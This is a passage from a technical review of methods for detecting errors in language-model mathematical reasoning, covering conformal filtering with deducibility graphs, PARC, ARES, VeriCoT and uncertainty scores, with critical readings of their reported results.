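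How well the guarantee protects against a poor graph depends on how people make the labels. To make "silver" labels, annotators judged whether each claim would be true if its ancestors in the graph were. A candidate passed if all its claims passed and none was missing an ancestor. If the graph lacks an arrow, a claim can pass under silver labels even though its premise is missing, and the lower half of the guarantee doesn't cover that gap. "Gold" labels avoid this problem because annotators judged whole candidates directly, without the graph. They take more work, since the number of candidates to judge can grow exponentially with the number of claims, while silver labels need only one judgement per claim.

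### Results on mathematics and word problems

The main experiment used competition problems from the MATH dataset, with answers from GPT-4 and a calibration set of 50. Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated the filter on silver labels and tested it on gold ones, and the results stayed within the guarantee's lower and upper bounds. The filter kept close to 80 per cent of claims at 90 per cent coherent factuality, and nearly 90 per cent of claims at 85 per cent coherent factuality. The independent filter fell short of its targets when judged by the coherent standard.

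They also tried a simple chain as the graph, with each claim relying on the one before. For most error rates, this kept fewer claims, because one doubtful claim removes everything after it. The graph's structure therefore mattered, in addition to the general idea of stopping at the first problem.

A second version of the score averaged each claim's own risk with the median risk of its descendants, the claims that depend on it directly or indirectly. In the pencil example, this raises the risk of C from 0.2 to 0.5, because the risk of E is 0.8. This version did best at strict targets, where it still kept at least 40 per cent of claims.

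Results on word problems from FELM, a second dataset, were less clear. The graph filter missed its target slightly, and the researchers had only silver labels, so they couldn't tell whether wrong graphs caused the miss. The chain worked better on FELM than on MATH, probably because the reasoning was more often linear.

A filtered output can keep most of its claims and still lack the final answer. With a permitted error rate of 10 per cent on MATH, 64 per cent of error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with independent filtering. The other 36 per cent did not solve the problem.

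The coherent outputs were easier for GPT-4o to check. It judged pairs of outputs, one from each filter, that differed but were alike in whether they contained a false claim. It reported a non-existent error in 17 per cent of the coherent outputs and 32 per cent of the independently filtered ones, and missed a real error in 2 and 5 per cent, respectively. The researchers did not test human readers.

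They also gave the filtered text back to the model with the original question and asked it to complete the solution. Without the filtered text, 28 per cent of solutions contained an error.

| Permitted error rate of the filter | Errors after completing coherent text | Errors after completing independently filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 14% | 18.8% |

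Independent filtering helped least at the strictest setting, possibly because it had removed so many premises that the remaining text was hard to build on. The guarantee doesn't cover the completed solutions, because the model has added new claims. Still, given the gain, it may be better to have the model complete a partial answer than to show that answer to the reader.

The researchers also tried to build graphs for biographies from FActScore. The graphs were nonsensical and contained loops of claims that relied on one another, because biographies have no inherent order of deduction. The method therefore improves on claim-by-claim filtering for reasoning but does not replace it everywhere.

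### Where the graph filter falls short

The quality of the graph depends on the model that generates it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked ten of GPT-4o's graphs by hand, and all ten met their definition. Only four of the first ten from Llama-3.1-70B did. When Llama produced a graph with a loop, the researchers replaced it with a simple chain. Even GPT-4o had difficulty with long answers containing many claims, where readers most need help tracing which claims depend on which.

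People can also disagree about what is deducible. A mathematician could say that step 3 of the straight-line problem follows from the coordinates in the question, because the missing slope takes one line to work out. A teacher might say the missing line is the part the student needs. A filter calibrated on the mathematician's labels would keep more claims than a filter calibrated on the teacher's, and the 90 per cent guarantee would mean something different in each case.

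The most serious practical problem is that the filter can avoid errors by removing most of an answer. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, tested the graph filter with its original type of score on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 MATH problems. The solutions averaged 7.3 claims, and 81 per cent of them had no errors. With a permitted error rate of 3 per cent, the filter kept an average of 0.73 claims per solution, so raising the share of error-free outputs from 81 to 97 per cent meant removing nine tenths of the claims.

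At a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, the filter kept 3.33 claims, or 46 per cent, far below the 80 per cent in the original experiment. The two tests used different problems, models and annotators, so it is unclear which result is more typical, but the lower figure shows that the original one doesn't hold for the method in general.

Part of the problem is that support frequency penalises unusual methods, because it doesn't check the reasoning itself. In one solution, all 12 claims were correct, but the model had used Vieta's formulas, which give the sum and product of an equation's roots, and the sampled solutions rarely did. Key steps had a support frequency of zero, and the filter deleted all 12 claims. ARES, the method by You and colleagues, instead checks each step against its premises.

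### Learning a better score

Hittesdorf and colleagues keep the graph filter but train its score to retain as many true claims as possible. Standard training adjusts a score in small steps, which works only if each small change affects the result gradually. Because the filter's decisions are all-or-nothing, the researchers replace them with smooth versions during training.

In the smooth version, a claim $v$ with risk $r_v$ has a probability $p_v$ of passing the limit $\tau$. Its probability of being kept, $q_v$, also depends on its $m$ ancestors:

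$$p_v = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau-r_v)/T}}, \qquad q_v = \Bigl(p_v \prod_{u \in \mathrm{Anc}(v)} p_u^{\gamma}\Bigr)^{1/(1+\gamma m)}$$

$T$ controls how gradual the limit is, and $\gamma$ controls how much the ancestors count. In the pencil example, with a limit of 0.5 and $\gamma = 1$, setting $T$ to 0.1 means that A and C each pass with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.27, so C's chance of being kept is 0.62. If $T$ is 0.01, that chance falls to 0.04, which is close to the result of the strict rule, where C is removed because B is missing. Similar substitutes handle the calibration and the choice of candidate.

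The trained score is a weighted sum of 30 features, including support frequency, a claim's position, its connections in the graph, and GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the claim is consistent with its ancestors. After training, the researchers use the score in the original all-or-nothing filter, so the conformal guarantee still applies. The table shows the share of claims kept with the original type of score and with the learned one. The MATH shares are the average number of claims kept divided by 7.3.

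| Permitted error rate | MATH, original | MATH, learned | Error-free outputs on MATH, learned | FELM, original | FELM, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 24% | 96.6% | 30% | 36% |
| 5% | 20% | 32% | 95.6% | 42% | 46% |
| 8% | 32% | 51% | 94.1% | 61% | 53% |
| 10% | 46% | 82% | 89.6% | 69% | 71% |

The paper's headline gain of 141 per cent comes from the first row, where the average rose from 0.73 to 1.76 claims. Even with the learned score, the output in that row contained less than a quarter of the solution, and the share of error-free outputs was slightly below the 97 per cent target. On MATH, the filter rejected every claim at permitted error rates of 1 and 2 per cent. The researchers attribute this to having too few labelled answers with errors.

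The gain at 10 per cent is more useful, because the filter then keeps most of the text instead of discarding over half of it. The small shortfalls from the targets are not a strong objection, because the original score had similar ones. But the gains were smaller on FELM, where the original score kept more claims at permitted error rates of 6 to 8 per cent. FELM solutions averaged only 4.0 claims, and support frequency separated true claims from false ones better there.

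A score can be better at filtering claims without being better at estimating how likely each one is to be true. With a permitted error rate of 9 per cent on MATH, the learned score kept about twice as many claims as the original score, yet on average it gave false claims slightly more confidence than true ones. The training rewards only the number of true claims that survive the filter, not how well the score ranks individual claims, so the score shouldn't be treated as the chance that a particular claim is right.

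On MATH, a claim's connections in the graph had the most influence on the learned score, followed by its position and then its support frequency. These features saved nine of the 12 correct claims from removal in the solution that used Vieta's formulas. But a propagated error can also be well connected and appear late in a solution. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not carry over to solutions that are well structured but wrong.

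### Rewriting a claim instead of deleting it

A system can replace a doubtful claim while the model is still writing, so that filtering doesn't leave the answer empty. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) proposes this for scientific problems. Its system checks each statement using rules for physical laws, a language model's judgement, and a comparison of the text with the equations or images. If the highest of the three weighted risk scores exceeds a threshold, the system keeps the statements that have passed and has the model continue from them in a different way. It also updates a deducibility graph as the answer grows.

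This addresses the cause of propagated errors, because the model never builds on a statement that the system has rejected. The system averaged 2.16 attempts and about 16 checks per problem. On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, the full system answered 50.1 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for GPT-4. The paper's measure of scientific validity rose from 76.8 to 91.7 per cent. On MATH, the system's accuracy was 48.9 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for GPT-4 and 71.2 per cent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

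These figures are weak evidence for the method. The paper states that the system runs on Doubao, but the baseline without the checks has exactly the same scores as GPT-4, so it is unclear how much the system improves on Doubao. The paper also gives GPT-4's accuracy on PhyX as 43.5 per cent in one place and 45.8 per cent in another. A version that checked statements during writing but left out the graph did better on PhyX than the full system, with 53.1 per cent accuracy and 92.1 per cent validity, so there is no sign that the graph helped there. The paper describes the failure with biography graphs in the same words as Rubin-Toles and colleagues, so that description isn't independent confirmation.

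The theory also has a gap, because it holds only if the checks never approve an error. Mo and colleagues argue that every statement before the first rejected one must be valid because it passed the checks. But if a checker approved the wrong product in the pencil problem, 398 would become part of the verified text, and every later attempt would start from it.

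## Checking each step against its own premises

The graph filter measured doubt by how rarely fresh samples repeated a claim, so it deleted a correct solution that used an unusual method. A checker that reads the reasoning itself could avoid that mistake. But if it reads all the steps at once, it may accept a step because an earlier wrong step supports it. In the miscopied algebra, for example, x = 5 follows correctly from the wrong equation 5x = 9x − 20. Two methods from 2025 address this by controlling which earlier steps the checker sees or may rely on.

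### Finding what a step relies on

Mukherjee and colleagues turn a solution into a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC), in which each step comes with a list of the earlier steps it depends on. The list must be sufficient to verify the step, and removing any entry must make the step unverifiable. In the pencil problem, the premises of "398 − 58 = 340" are the line that produced 398 and the question, which supplies the 58.

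A language model can find a step's premises in one query, or it can consider each earlier step separately. A ten-step solution has 45 pairs of steps, so the pairwise approach soon requires many more queries. The pairwise approach also did worse overall. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, it raised GPT-4o's recall (the share of true premises it found) from 94 to 99 per cent but lowered its precision (the share of reported premises that were real) from 89 to 75 per cent. The model tended to report indirect dependencies as direct ones.

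Recall matters more than precision here, because a missing premise can make a sound step impossible to verify, while an extra one adds only a little text to the check. With one query per step, Llama-3.1-70B had a recall of 96 to 98 per cent across four sets of mathematics problems, and GPT-4o had 90 to 94 per cent. Precision was lower, between 69 and 86 per cent for the two models. Qwen2.5-7B found only 60 to 73 per cent of the premises, so the method needs a fairly capable model.

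The reference premises came from o1-preview, and a manual check found discrepancies in 4 of 71 samples, typically extra premises. The more recent *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses much the same procedure, with GPT-5 picking the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify the next one.

### Checking the steps and tracing the errors

Once PARC has the premises, it labels the steps in three passes. A language model first checks each step in isolation for mathematical mistakes, then checks whether the step is consistent with its premises. A simple program then follows the links and marks a step as a propagated error if it passed both checks but relies on a wrong step. In the pencil problem, the model has to catch only 17 × 24 = 398. The program then marks the 340 pencils and the 34 bags as propagated errors.

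Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on PERL, their set of 607 solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B. 203 had the right answer and 214 had a wrong one. For the other 190, GPT-4o inserted an error into a correct solution and adjusted the later steps to match. In the baseline, the checking model received the question and all the steps so far, and labeled the newest step directly. The table gives the percentage of steps labeled correctly, first for the baseline and then for PARC.

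| Checking model | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH (competition) | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 → 64.5 | 60.2 → 54.9 | 55.1 → 59.2 | 59.5 → 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.4 → 81.9 | 69.8 → 75.5 | 63.5 → 72.5 | 69.5 → 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.1 → 80.6 | 67.5 → 77.3 | 62.5 → 74.4 | 62.2 → 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 → 79.8 | 66.5 → 76.5 | 68.6 → 73.0 | 69.4 → 79.4 |

The three larger models gained between 4 and 17 points. Most of the improvement came from better labelling of propagated errors, which the baseline nearly always missed. In grade-school solutions with wrong answers, Llama-3.1-70B correctly labelled 12 per cent of propagated errors in the baseline and 57.5 per cent with PARC. Its accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent on native errors but fell from 97 to 89 per cent on correct steps.

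It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from hiding irrelevant text. The baseline model had to apply the definition of a propagated error itself, whereas in PARC a program does this. The model in PARC also answers two narrow questions instead of one broad one. A fairer baseline would use the same narrow questions and error tracing but show the model the full solution. The gain on native errors is better evidence that the shorter context helps, because finding them doesn't involve tracing, though the change of questions could also explain some of that gain.

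PARC also raises more false alarms. On competition solutions with the right answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6 to 91.8 per cent, Llama-3.1-70B's from 96 to 78 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 91 to 51. One false alarm can affect many steps, because the program then marks every step that depends on the wrongly flagged one.

Premise extraction does not seem to limit accuracy much, at least for short solutions. Giving the three larger models the reference premises changed their accuracy by at most 3.5 points. But the chains averaged 7.3 steps, and finding premises in a long proof is probably harder. Inserted errors were easier to find than natural ones. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 86 per cent of steps correctly in grade-school solutions with inserted errors and 75 per cent in those with natural errors, so tests that rely on inserted errors may overstate a checker's accuracy.

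### Accepting earlier steps by chance

PARC treats each step as either right or wrong, which You et al. call a brittle way to handle errors carried over from earlier steps. Their method, Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES), accepts a doubtful step in some runs but not others, then averages the results for the steps that follow.

ARES starts from base claims $C_1, \dots, C_n$, the facts and rules in the question, and scores the derived claims $C_{n+1}, \dots, C_{n+m}$, the steps of the solution. It needs an entailment model $\mathcal{E}(P, H)$ that gives the probability that a set of premises $P$ supports a statement $H$. In the main experiments, a language model picks one of seven labels from "Very Unlikely" to "Very Likely", and the system converts the label to a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm then works as follows:

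1. Accept or reject each base claim at random, using a probability $p_i$ chosen in advance.
2. Score the next step from the accepted claims only, and record the score.
3. Accept the step with a probability equal to its score, and continue until the last step.
4. Repeat the whole pass $N$ times and average the recorded scores for each step.

To write this as a formula, let $\alpha_j$ be 1 if the pass accepts claim $j$ and 0 if it rejects it. The probability of a particular selection of base claims is

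$$\Pr[\alpha_{1:n}] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\alpha_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\alpha_i}$$

The published formula has $\alpha_i$ as the second exponent too, which must be a misprint. A rejected claim would then contribute a factor of 1 and an accepted one $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the probabilities would not generally add up to 1. Each step then multiplies the probability by $e_k$ if the pass accepts it, or by $1-e_k$ if not, where $e_k$ is the step's entailment score given the claims accepted so far:

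$$\Pr[\alpha_{1:n+k}] = \Pr[\alpha_{1:n+k-1}]\; e_k^{\alpha_{n+k}}(1-e_k)^{1-\alpha_{n+k}}$$

The paper prints only the factor for acceptance, although its algorithm handles both cases. The final score for step $k$ is its average entailment over all possible selections of earlier claims:

$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha \in \{0,1\}^{n+k-1}} \Pr[\alpha]\;\mathcal{E}\bigl(C(\alpha),\, C_{n+k}\bigr)$$

where $C(\alpha)$ is the set of accepted claims. Suppose the question supports step 1 with probability 0.2. Step 2 has an entailment score of 0.95 if step 1 is among the accepted claims and 0.05 if it isn't. ARES gives step 2 a score of

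$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.23$$

A checker that treats all the earlier text as true would give step 2 a score of 0.95. ARES detects that step 2 follows from step 1 without assuming that step 1 is true.

ARES gives the entailment model every accepted claim instead of extracting each step's premises, so the model must pick out the relevant ones. The results also depend on how decisive the entailment scores are. Suppose each later step scores 0.95 if the step before it is accepted and 0.05 if it isn't. Step 10 would then score 0.38 if step 1 scored 0.2, and 0.69 if step 1 scored 1. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.31 because small doubts about each link add up. If unsupported steps scored exactly 0 instead, every step after a completely unsupported one would also score 0.

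### What 265 samples guarantee

Computing $\tau_k$ exactly means adding up every selection of earlier claims, and their number doubles with each additional claim. ARES estimates it by sampling. For a single step, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of $N$ samples is off by $\varepsilon$ or more to $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Adding up that chance over $m$ steps and requiring the total to be at most $\delta$ gives

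$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ten steps, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, the required number of samples is ln(200)/0.02, which rounds up to 265. With at least 90 per cent probability, all ten estimates are then within 0.1 of their exact values. Increasing the chain to 50 steps raises the number only to 346, but halving the permitted error quadruples it.

You et al. describe the ARES result as a statistical guarantee of soundness, but it only limits the error in estimating $\tau_k$, which depends entirely on the entailment model. If that model gives 17 × 24 = 398 a score of 0.95, more samples only bring the estimate closer to 0.95. Conformal filtering gives a stronger kind of guarantee because it is calibrated on answers that people have labelled as right or wrong. ARES also uses labelled examples to choose the score below which a step counts as wrong,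 but its guarantee doesn't cover how often that decision is correct.

### Results on four benchmarks

You et al. compared ARES with several alternatives on PRMBench, DeltaBench (a set of long reasoning chains), and their own ClaimTrees and recipe datasets. One alternative scores each step against all the earlier text, another scores it against only the base claims, and a third is a plain language-model judge that reads the whole chain and marks every step. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

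| Benchmark | Model | ARES | All earlier text | Base claims alone | Whole-chain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.484 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees | GPT-4o-mini | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.619 | 0.628 |
| Recipes | GPT-4o-mini | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.589 | 0.530 |
| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.530 | 0.675 |
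| DeltaBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.579 | 0.494 |
| ClaimTrees | Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 0.480 | 0.521 | 0.502 |
| Recipes | Qwen3-4B | 0.517 | 0.384 | 0.367 | 0.366 |

The paper's main result is that ARES averaged a macro-F1 of 72.1 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, about 8 points above the average for the best alternative on each benchmark. About 85 per cent of that advantage comes from ClaimTrees, where ARES scored 90.3 per cent. On PRMBench, ARES and the judge were practically tied with GPT-4o-mini, although the paper describes ARES as the best. With Qwen3-4B, the judge was clearly better on PRMBench, and ARES scored 51.7 per cent on the recipes, against 60.1 per cent for a version of ROSCOE, an older method that compares steps in pairs.

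In one ClaimTrees example, the solution uses a rule for getting from AZ to SG that isn't in the question, then a rule for getting from SG to C6 that is. The judge and the check against all earlier text both rejected the invented rule, but scored the next step 1.00 because SG was already in the text. ARES scored both steps 0. In another test, You and colleagues inserted false steps that no later step relied on. All three methods then had a macro-F1 of at least 0.96, so ARES's advantage seems to come from detecting propagated errors.

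That advantage also grows with the length of the chain. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on ClaimTrees, with ARES always accepting the base claims:

| Steps in the chain | ARES | All earlier text | Whole-chain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.673 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.538 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.387 | 0.482 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.340 | 0.385 |

ClaimTrees is an unusually favourable test for ARES because its rules are explicit, so a step that depends on a missing rule clearly lacks support. Every step after the first error also counts as wrong, but the paper reports no baseline that uses step position alone. On the recipes, where sound steps can follow unsound ones, ARES led the best alternative by only 0.044 with GPT-4o-mini.

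On natural reasoning, the check against all earlier text did about as well as ARES in three of the four comparisons. Besides the labelling gaps mentioned earlier, You and colleagues point to the small number of propagated errors in natural datasets. It is therefore unclear whether ARES would help more on real solutions with better labels. PERL has 741 steps labelled as propagated errors and 764 as native errors, so propagated errors are common in at least some model-written mathematics.

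ARES can also help choose between solutions. Given an original PRMBench solution and its corrupted version, ARES picked the original 66 per cent of the time using only the last step's score. The check against all earlier text did so 24 per cent of the time, which is below chance, presumably because it often gave both last steps the same score and ties counted as failures. When scores were averaged over all steps, the simpler check did better, with 79 per cent against 73 per cent for ARES. The last ARES score therefore carries information about the earlier steps that an ordinary last score lacks, but averaging the simpler check's scores worked best in this test.

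### Cost and the quality of the checker

A ten-step solution could require 2,650 entailment scores at the settings above. The actual number is much smaller because ARES reuses a score whenever the same step comes up again with the same accepted claims. It needed 3 per cent of the theoretical number on five-step ClaimTrees chains and 31 per cent on DeltaBench, where the entailment model's scores were less decisive.

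Fewer samples are often enough. Raising the permitted error from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the number of samples required from 265 to 17. With GPT-4o-mini, this change lowered macro-F1 from 0.640 to 0.595 on PRMBench and from 0.708 to 0.687 on DeltaBench, but hardly affected it on the two datasets with built-in errors. For a score between 0 and 1, a formal guarantee that allows an error of 0.4 is almost worthless, so the method's practical value doesn't depend much on it.

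The version of ARES that needs the least compute may be good enough when the rules are clear. If the entailment model answers only yes or no and ARES always accepts the base claims, every pass is identical, so one is enough. On ClaimTrees, this version stayed within 0.03 of the probabilistic one at every length. Most of the benefit there must therefore come from discarding rejected steps, while averaging over uncertain ones adds little. You et al. caution that more ambiguous text could give a different result.

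A weak checker is a more serious limit than the computation ARES needs. Qwen3-4B often accepted the next claim whether or not it followed, and ARES can't discard an error that its entailment model accepts. A specialised checker can reduce the need for ARES. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, had a macro-F1 of 0.749 on PRMBench when used directly and 0.736 inside ARES. On ten-step ClaimTrees chains, it scored 0.594 directly and 0.733 inside ARES. It still scored 0.715 when it checked each step against all earlier text, so excluding doubtful steps added very little with this checker.

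### Premises that nobody wrote down

Both methods assume that a sound step follows from something already stated, but people and models often leave out what seems obvious. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that states that Charlie was born in 2005 and then that he is at most 18 in 2023. The second statement is correct, but a strict check would reject it because it relies on an unstated rule connecting age and year of birth.

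VeriCoT translates each step into formal logic and uses an automated solver to test whether it follows from what came before. If it doesn't, a language model proposes missing premises from the question, supporting documents or common sense, and the solver tests the step again. The table shows how much adding premises affects the share of solutions in which every step passes.

| Dataset | Passing without added premises | Passing with added premises | Right answers among those that pass | Right answers overall |
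|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Without the added premises, the check rejects nearly everything, including many solutions with the right answer. With them, a false premise can let a bad step pass. A language-model judge rated 84 to 93 per cent of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, and 77 to 81 per cent necessary. Passing the check is useful evidence of correctness for the logic puzzles but much weaker evidence for the biomedical answers, where the share of right answers rose by only three points.

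Failing the check is even weaker evidence, since most solutions failed although more than three quarters of the answers were right. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) therefore treats a step that fails as unverified rather than wrong. The step may have failed because its list of premises was incomplete or because it was translated badly into logic. When a claim doesn't follow from its stated support, the system checks it again using all the original premises. PARC could use a similar second check before it marks a step as wrong and passes the label on to everything that depends on it.

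### Checking larger pieces of a proof

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model make a proof's premises explicit before checking it. The model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. It then checks each module, assuming that the results the module uses are correct but verifying that the conditions for using them hold. In one competition proof, an earlier result established that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later module wrongly took this to mean that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign, and the model caught the error.

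A further query turns the reported flaws into a verdict on the proof, so a typo need not lead to rejection. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90 per cent of the wrong steps with either the modular method or a single reading of the whole proof, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On a harder set of 100 research papers with 109 known mistakes, the modular method was clearly better at finding errors. That set labels only mistakes that the papers' authors disclosed, so some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors.

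Rewriting the proof can change it, for instance by filling a gap in the original. Barkallah and colleagues include an optional stage in which the model compares the two versions and repairs discrepancies. As with extracted premises, the verdict applies to the original proof only if the rewritten one is faithful to it.

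## How well uncertainty scores find errors in mathematical work

In PARC and ARES, a language model judges each step. Uncertainty scores instead use signals from the model that wrote the solution, such as its word probabilities or how much its attempts vary. In mathematics, a score for the final answer can help a reader decide whether to accept it, and scores for the steps can help the reader find a mistake. So far, the answer scores have been more dependable.

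### Agreement between final answers

Grouping answers by meaning, the hard part of semantic entropy, is easy in mathematics because a program can usually tell that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. A developer has the model solve the problem several times from the start, ignores the working and counts how often each final answer appears.

Suppose ten attempts at the pencil problem end with 35 bags seven times, 34 bags twice and 36 bags once. The most common answer has a share of 0.7, and the entropy is

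$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. The two measures usually agree, but entropy also depends on how the minority splits.

| Ten answers split as | Share of the most common answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
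| All different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Neither measure shows whether 35 is right. If all ten solutions leave out the 58 pencils that the shop gives away, they all arrive at 40 full bags. The entropy is then zero, the same as for ten correct answers.

Agreement still works fairly well on average. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, tested it with five samples per question on nine open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.66 on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 0.80 on competition problems (MATH). Asking the models for their confidence gave only 0.55 and 0.57, in line with Theron's results for confidence in individual steps.

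Counting answers ignores the working, which may also be informative. If seven solutions reach 35 by much the same steps, the model is arguably less uncertain than if they take seven unrelated routes. *GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the working by merging equivalent steps from the sampled solutions into one graph. Each step gets a score from its word probabilities, and the method passes these scores through the graph to a final point that represents the answer. On Qwen3-4B, the best version had an AUROC of 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.80 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

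The paper reports a large lead over 45 other methods, but its AUROC figures for many of them look reversed. On GSM8K, one method has an AUROC of 0.25, far worse than guessing, yet it scores well on the prediction rejection ratio, another ranking measure in the same table. If 0.25 should be 0.75, the graph's lead over the best other method on GSM8K falls from 21 points to 12. The graph also leads on the prediction rejection ratio, with 82 against 61 out of 100, so it probably ranks answers better, though by less than the paper suggests. The tests covered only Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

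### The probability of the answer's words

Reading confidence from the word probabilities of a single solution takes less computation than sampling several. However, the probability of the final answer is a poor guide to whether the solution is correct, because the working has almost determined the answer by then. This is why the wrong answer of 34 bags had a probability of 0.99 in the pencil problem.

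The useful quantity is again the probability of the answer given only the question, but calculating it exactly would require adding up every solution the model could have written. Li and colleagues' method, UQAC, approximates it by keeping only the words that matter most to the answer. It finds these words using attention weights, the numbers inside a model that set how much each earlier word contributes to predicting the next one.

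Starting from the answer, UQAC picks up to three earlier words with the highest attention weights, then the words with the most influence on those, and so on back to the question. From this "attention chain", it keeps up to ten words whose internal representations are most similar to the answer's. The simpler version of the score multiplies the probabilities of these words and the answer. The full version also adds the probabilities of variants that replace one of the words with an alternative to which the model gave a probability above 0.01. This leaves about seven variants on average, which the model can evaluate in parallel.

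If the chain for the wrong pencil solution consists of 398, 340 and 34, the product is 0.35 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.34. The variants add little because 34 is an unlikely answer after 408. The result matches the share of fresh attempts that reach 34, as intended. If the attention weights had left out 398, the product would have been 0.97, so the method works only if the chain includes the words where the solution could have gone another way.

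The table shows averages over the nine models.

| Score for the answer | GSM8K, AUROC | GSM8K, ECE | MATH, AUROC | MATH, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer after the full solution | 0.607 | 0.484 | 0.739 | 0.437 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.790 | 0.500 |
| UQAC, simpler version | 0.607 | 0.280 | 0.680 | 0.216 |
| UQAC, full version | 0.613 | 0.336 | 0.695 | 0.258 |
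| Agreement among five samples | 0.664 | 0.289 | 0.795 | 0.158 |

UQAC reduces overconfidence but doesn't rank answers any better than the plain answer probability does, and on MATH it ranks them worse. Agreement beats both versions on MATH by either measure, so UQAC mainly suits developers who can read a model's internals but can't generate extra samples.

Its gain in calibration is also hard to extrapolate to ordinary use. Li and colleagues removed some answers so that half of the remaining answers in each test were correct. A score that is always close to 1 then has an ECE of about 0.5, whatever the model's real success rate. If a model solved 90 per cent of the problems, the same score would have an ECE of only about 0.1, and a method that lowered the score could make calibration worse.

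The probability of the whole response ranks answers well because it reflects their length. Each extra word lowers the probability, and wrong solutions tend to be longer. The advantage shrinks when right and wrong solutions have similar lengths, as they did for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K.

### Matching steps across solutions

Agreement is harder to measure for steps than for answers, because two correct solutions may reach the same answer by mostly different steps. Suppose nine of ten correct solutions calculate 17 × 24 directly, while the tenth takes 20 × 24 = 480 and subtracts 3 × 24 = 72. Both steps are right, but neither appears in the other nine solutions, so a score that counts matches rates them as doubtful as a mistake that occurs only once. For the same reason, the graph filter deleted a correct solution that used Vieta's formulas.

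Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, expect this to be uncommon, because valid solutions tend to pass through the same intermediate results even if their order and wording differ. In their data, correct solutions typically had about 80 per cent of their structure in common with other correct ones, and incorrect solutions about 40 per cent. Stepwise Confidence Attribution therefore samples 20 solutions to a question, keeps the set $S$ that reached the known right answer, and scores a step $t$ by how well it matches them:

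$$c(t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\;\max_{t' \in s}\;\mathrm{sim}(t, t')$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity score, which comes either from an entailment model or from comparing sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each sentence's meaning). A second version, GIBS, turns each solution into a graph of intermediate results and finds the parts it shares with correct solutions. It then trains a small network on 2,000 of these graphs to predict which steps belong to the shared parts. The trained network can score a new solution without being given the right answer.

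The table shows AUROC for steps. The matching score is the entailment version of the formula.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, word entropy | 0.411 | 0.520 | 0.462 |
| GSM8K, matching | 0.710 | 0.745 | 0.660 |
| GSM8K, GIBS | 0.691 | 0.729 | 0.789 |
| MATH, word entropy | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| MATH, matching | 0.517 | 0.531 | 0.604 |
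| MATH, GIBS | 0.586 | 0.581 | 0.695 |

Matching works on grade-school problems, which have few sensible routes to the answer. On competition problems it is little better than guessing for two of the three models, as expected if correct solutions vary more there. GIBS does better but still scores below 0.6 for those two models. Its training can't remove the bias against unusual routes either, because the network learns to give low confidence to any step outside the shared part, including correct ones.

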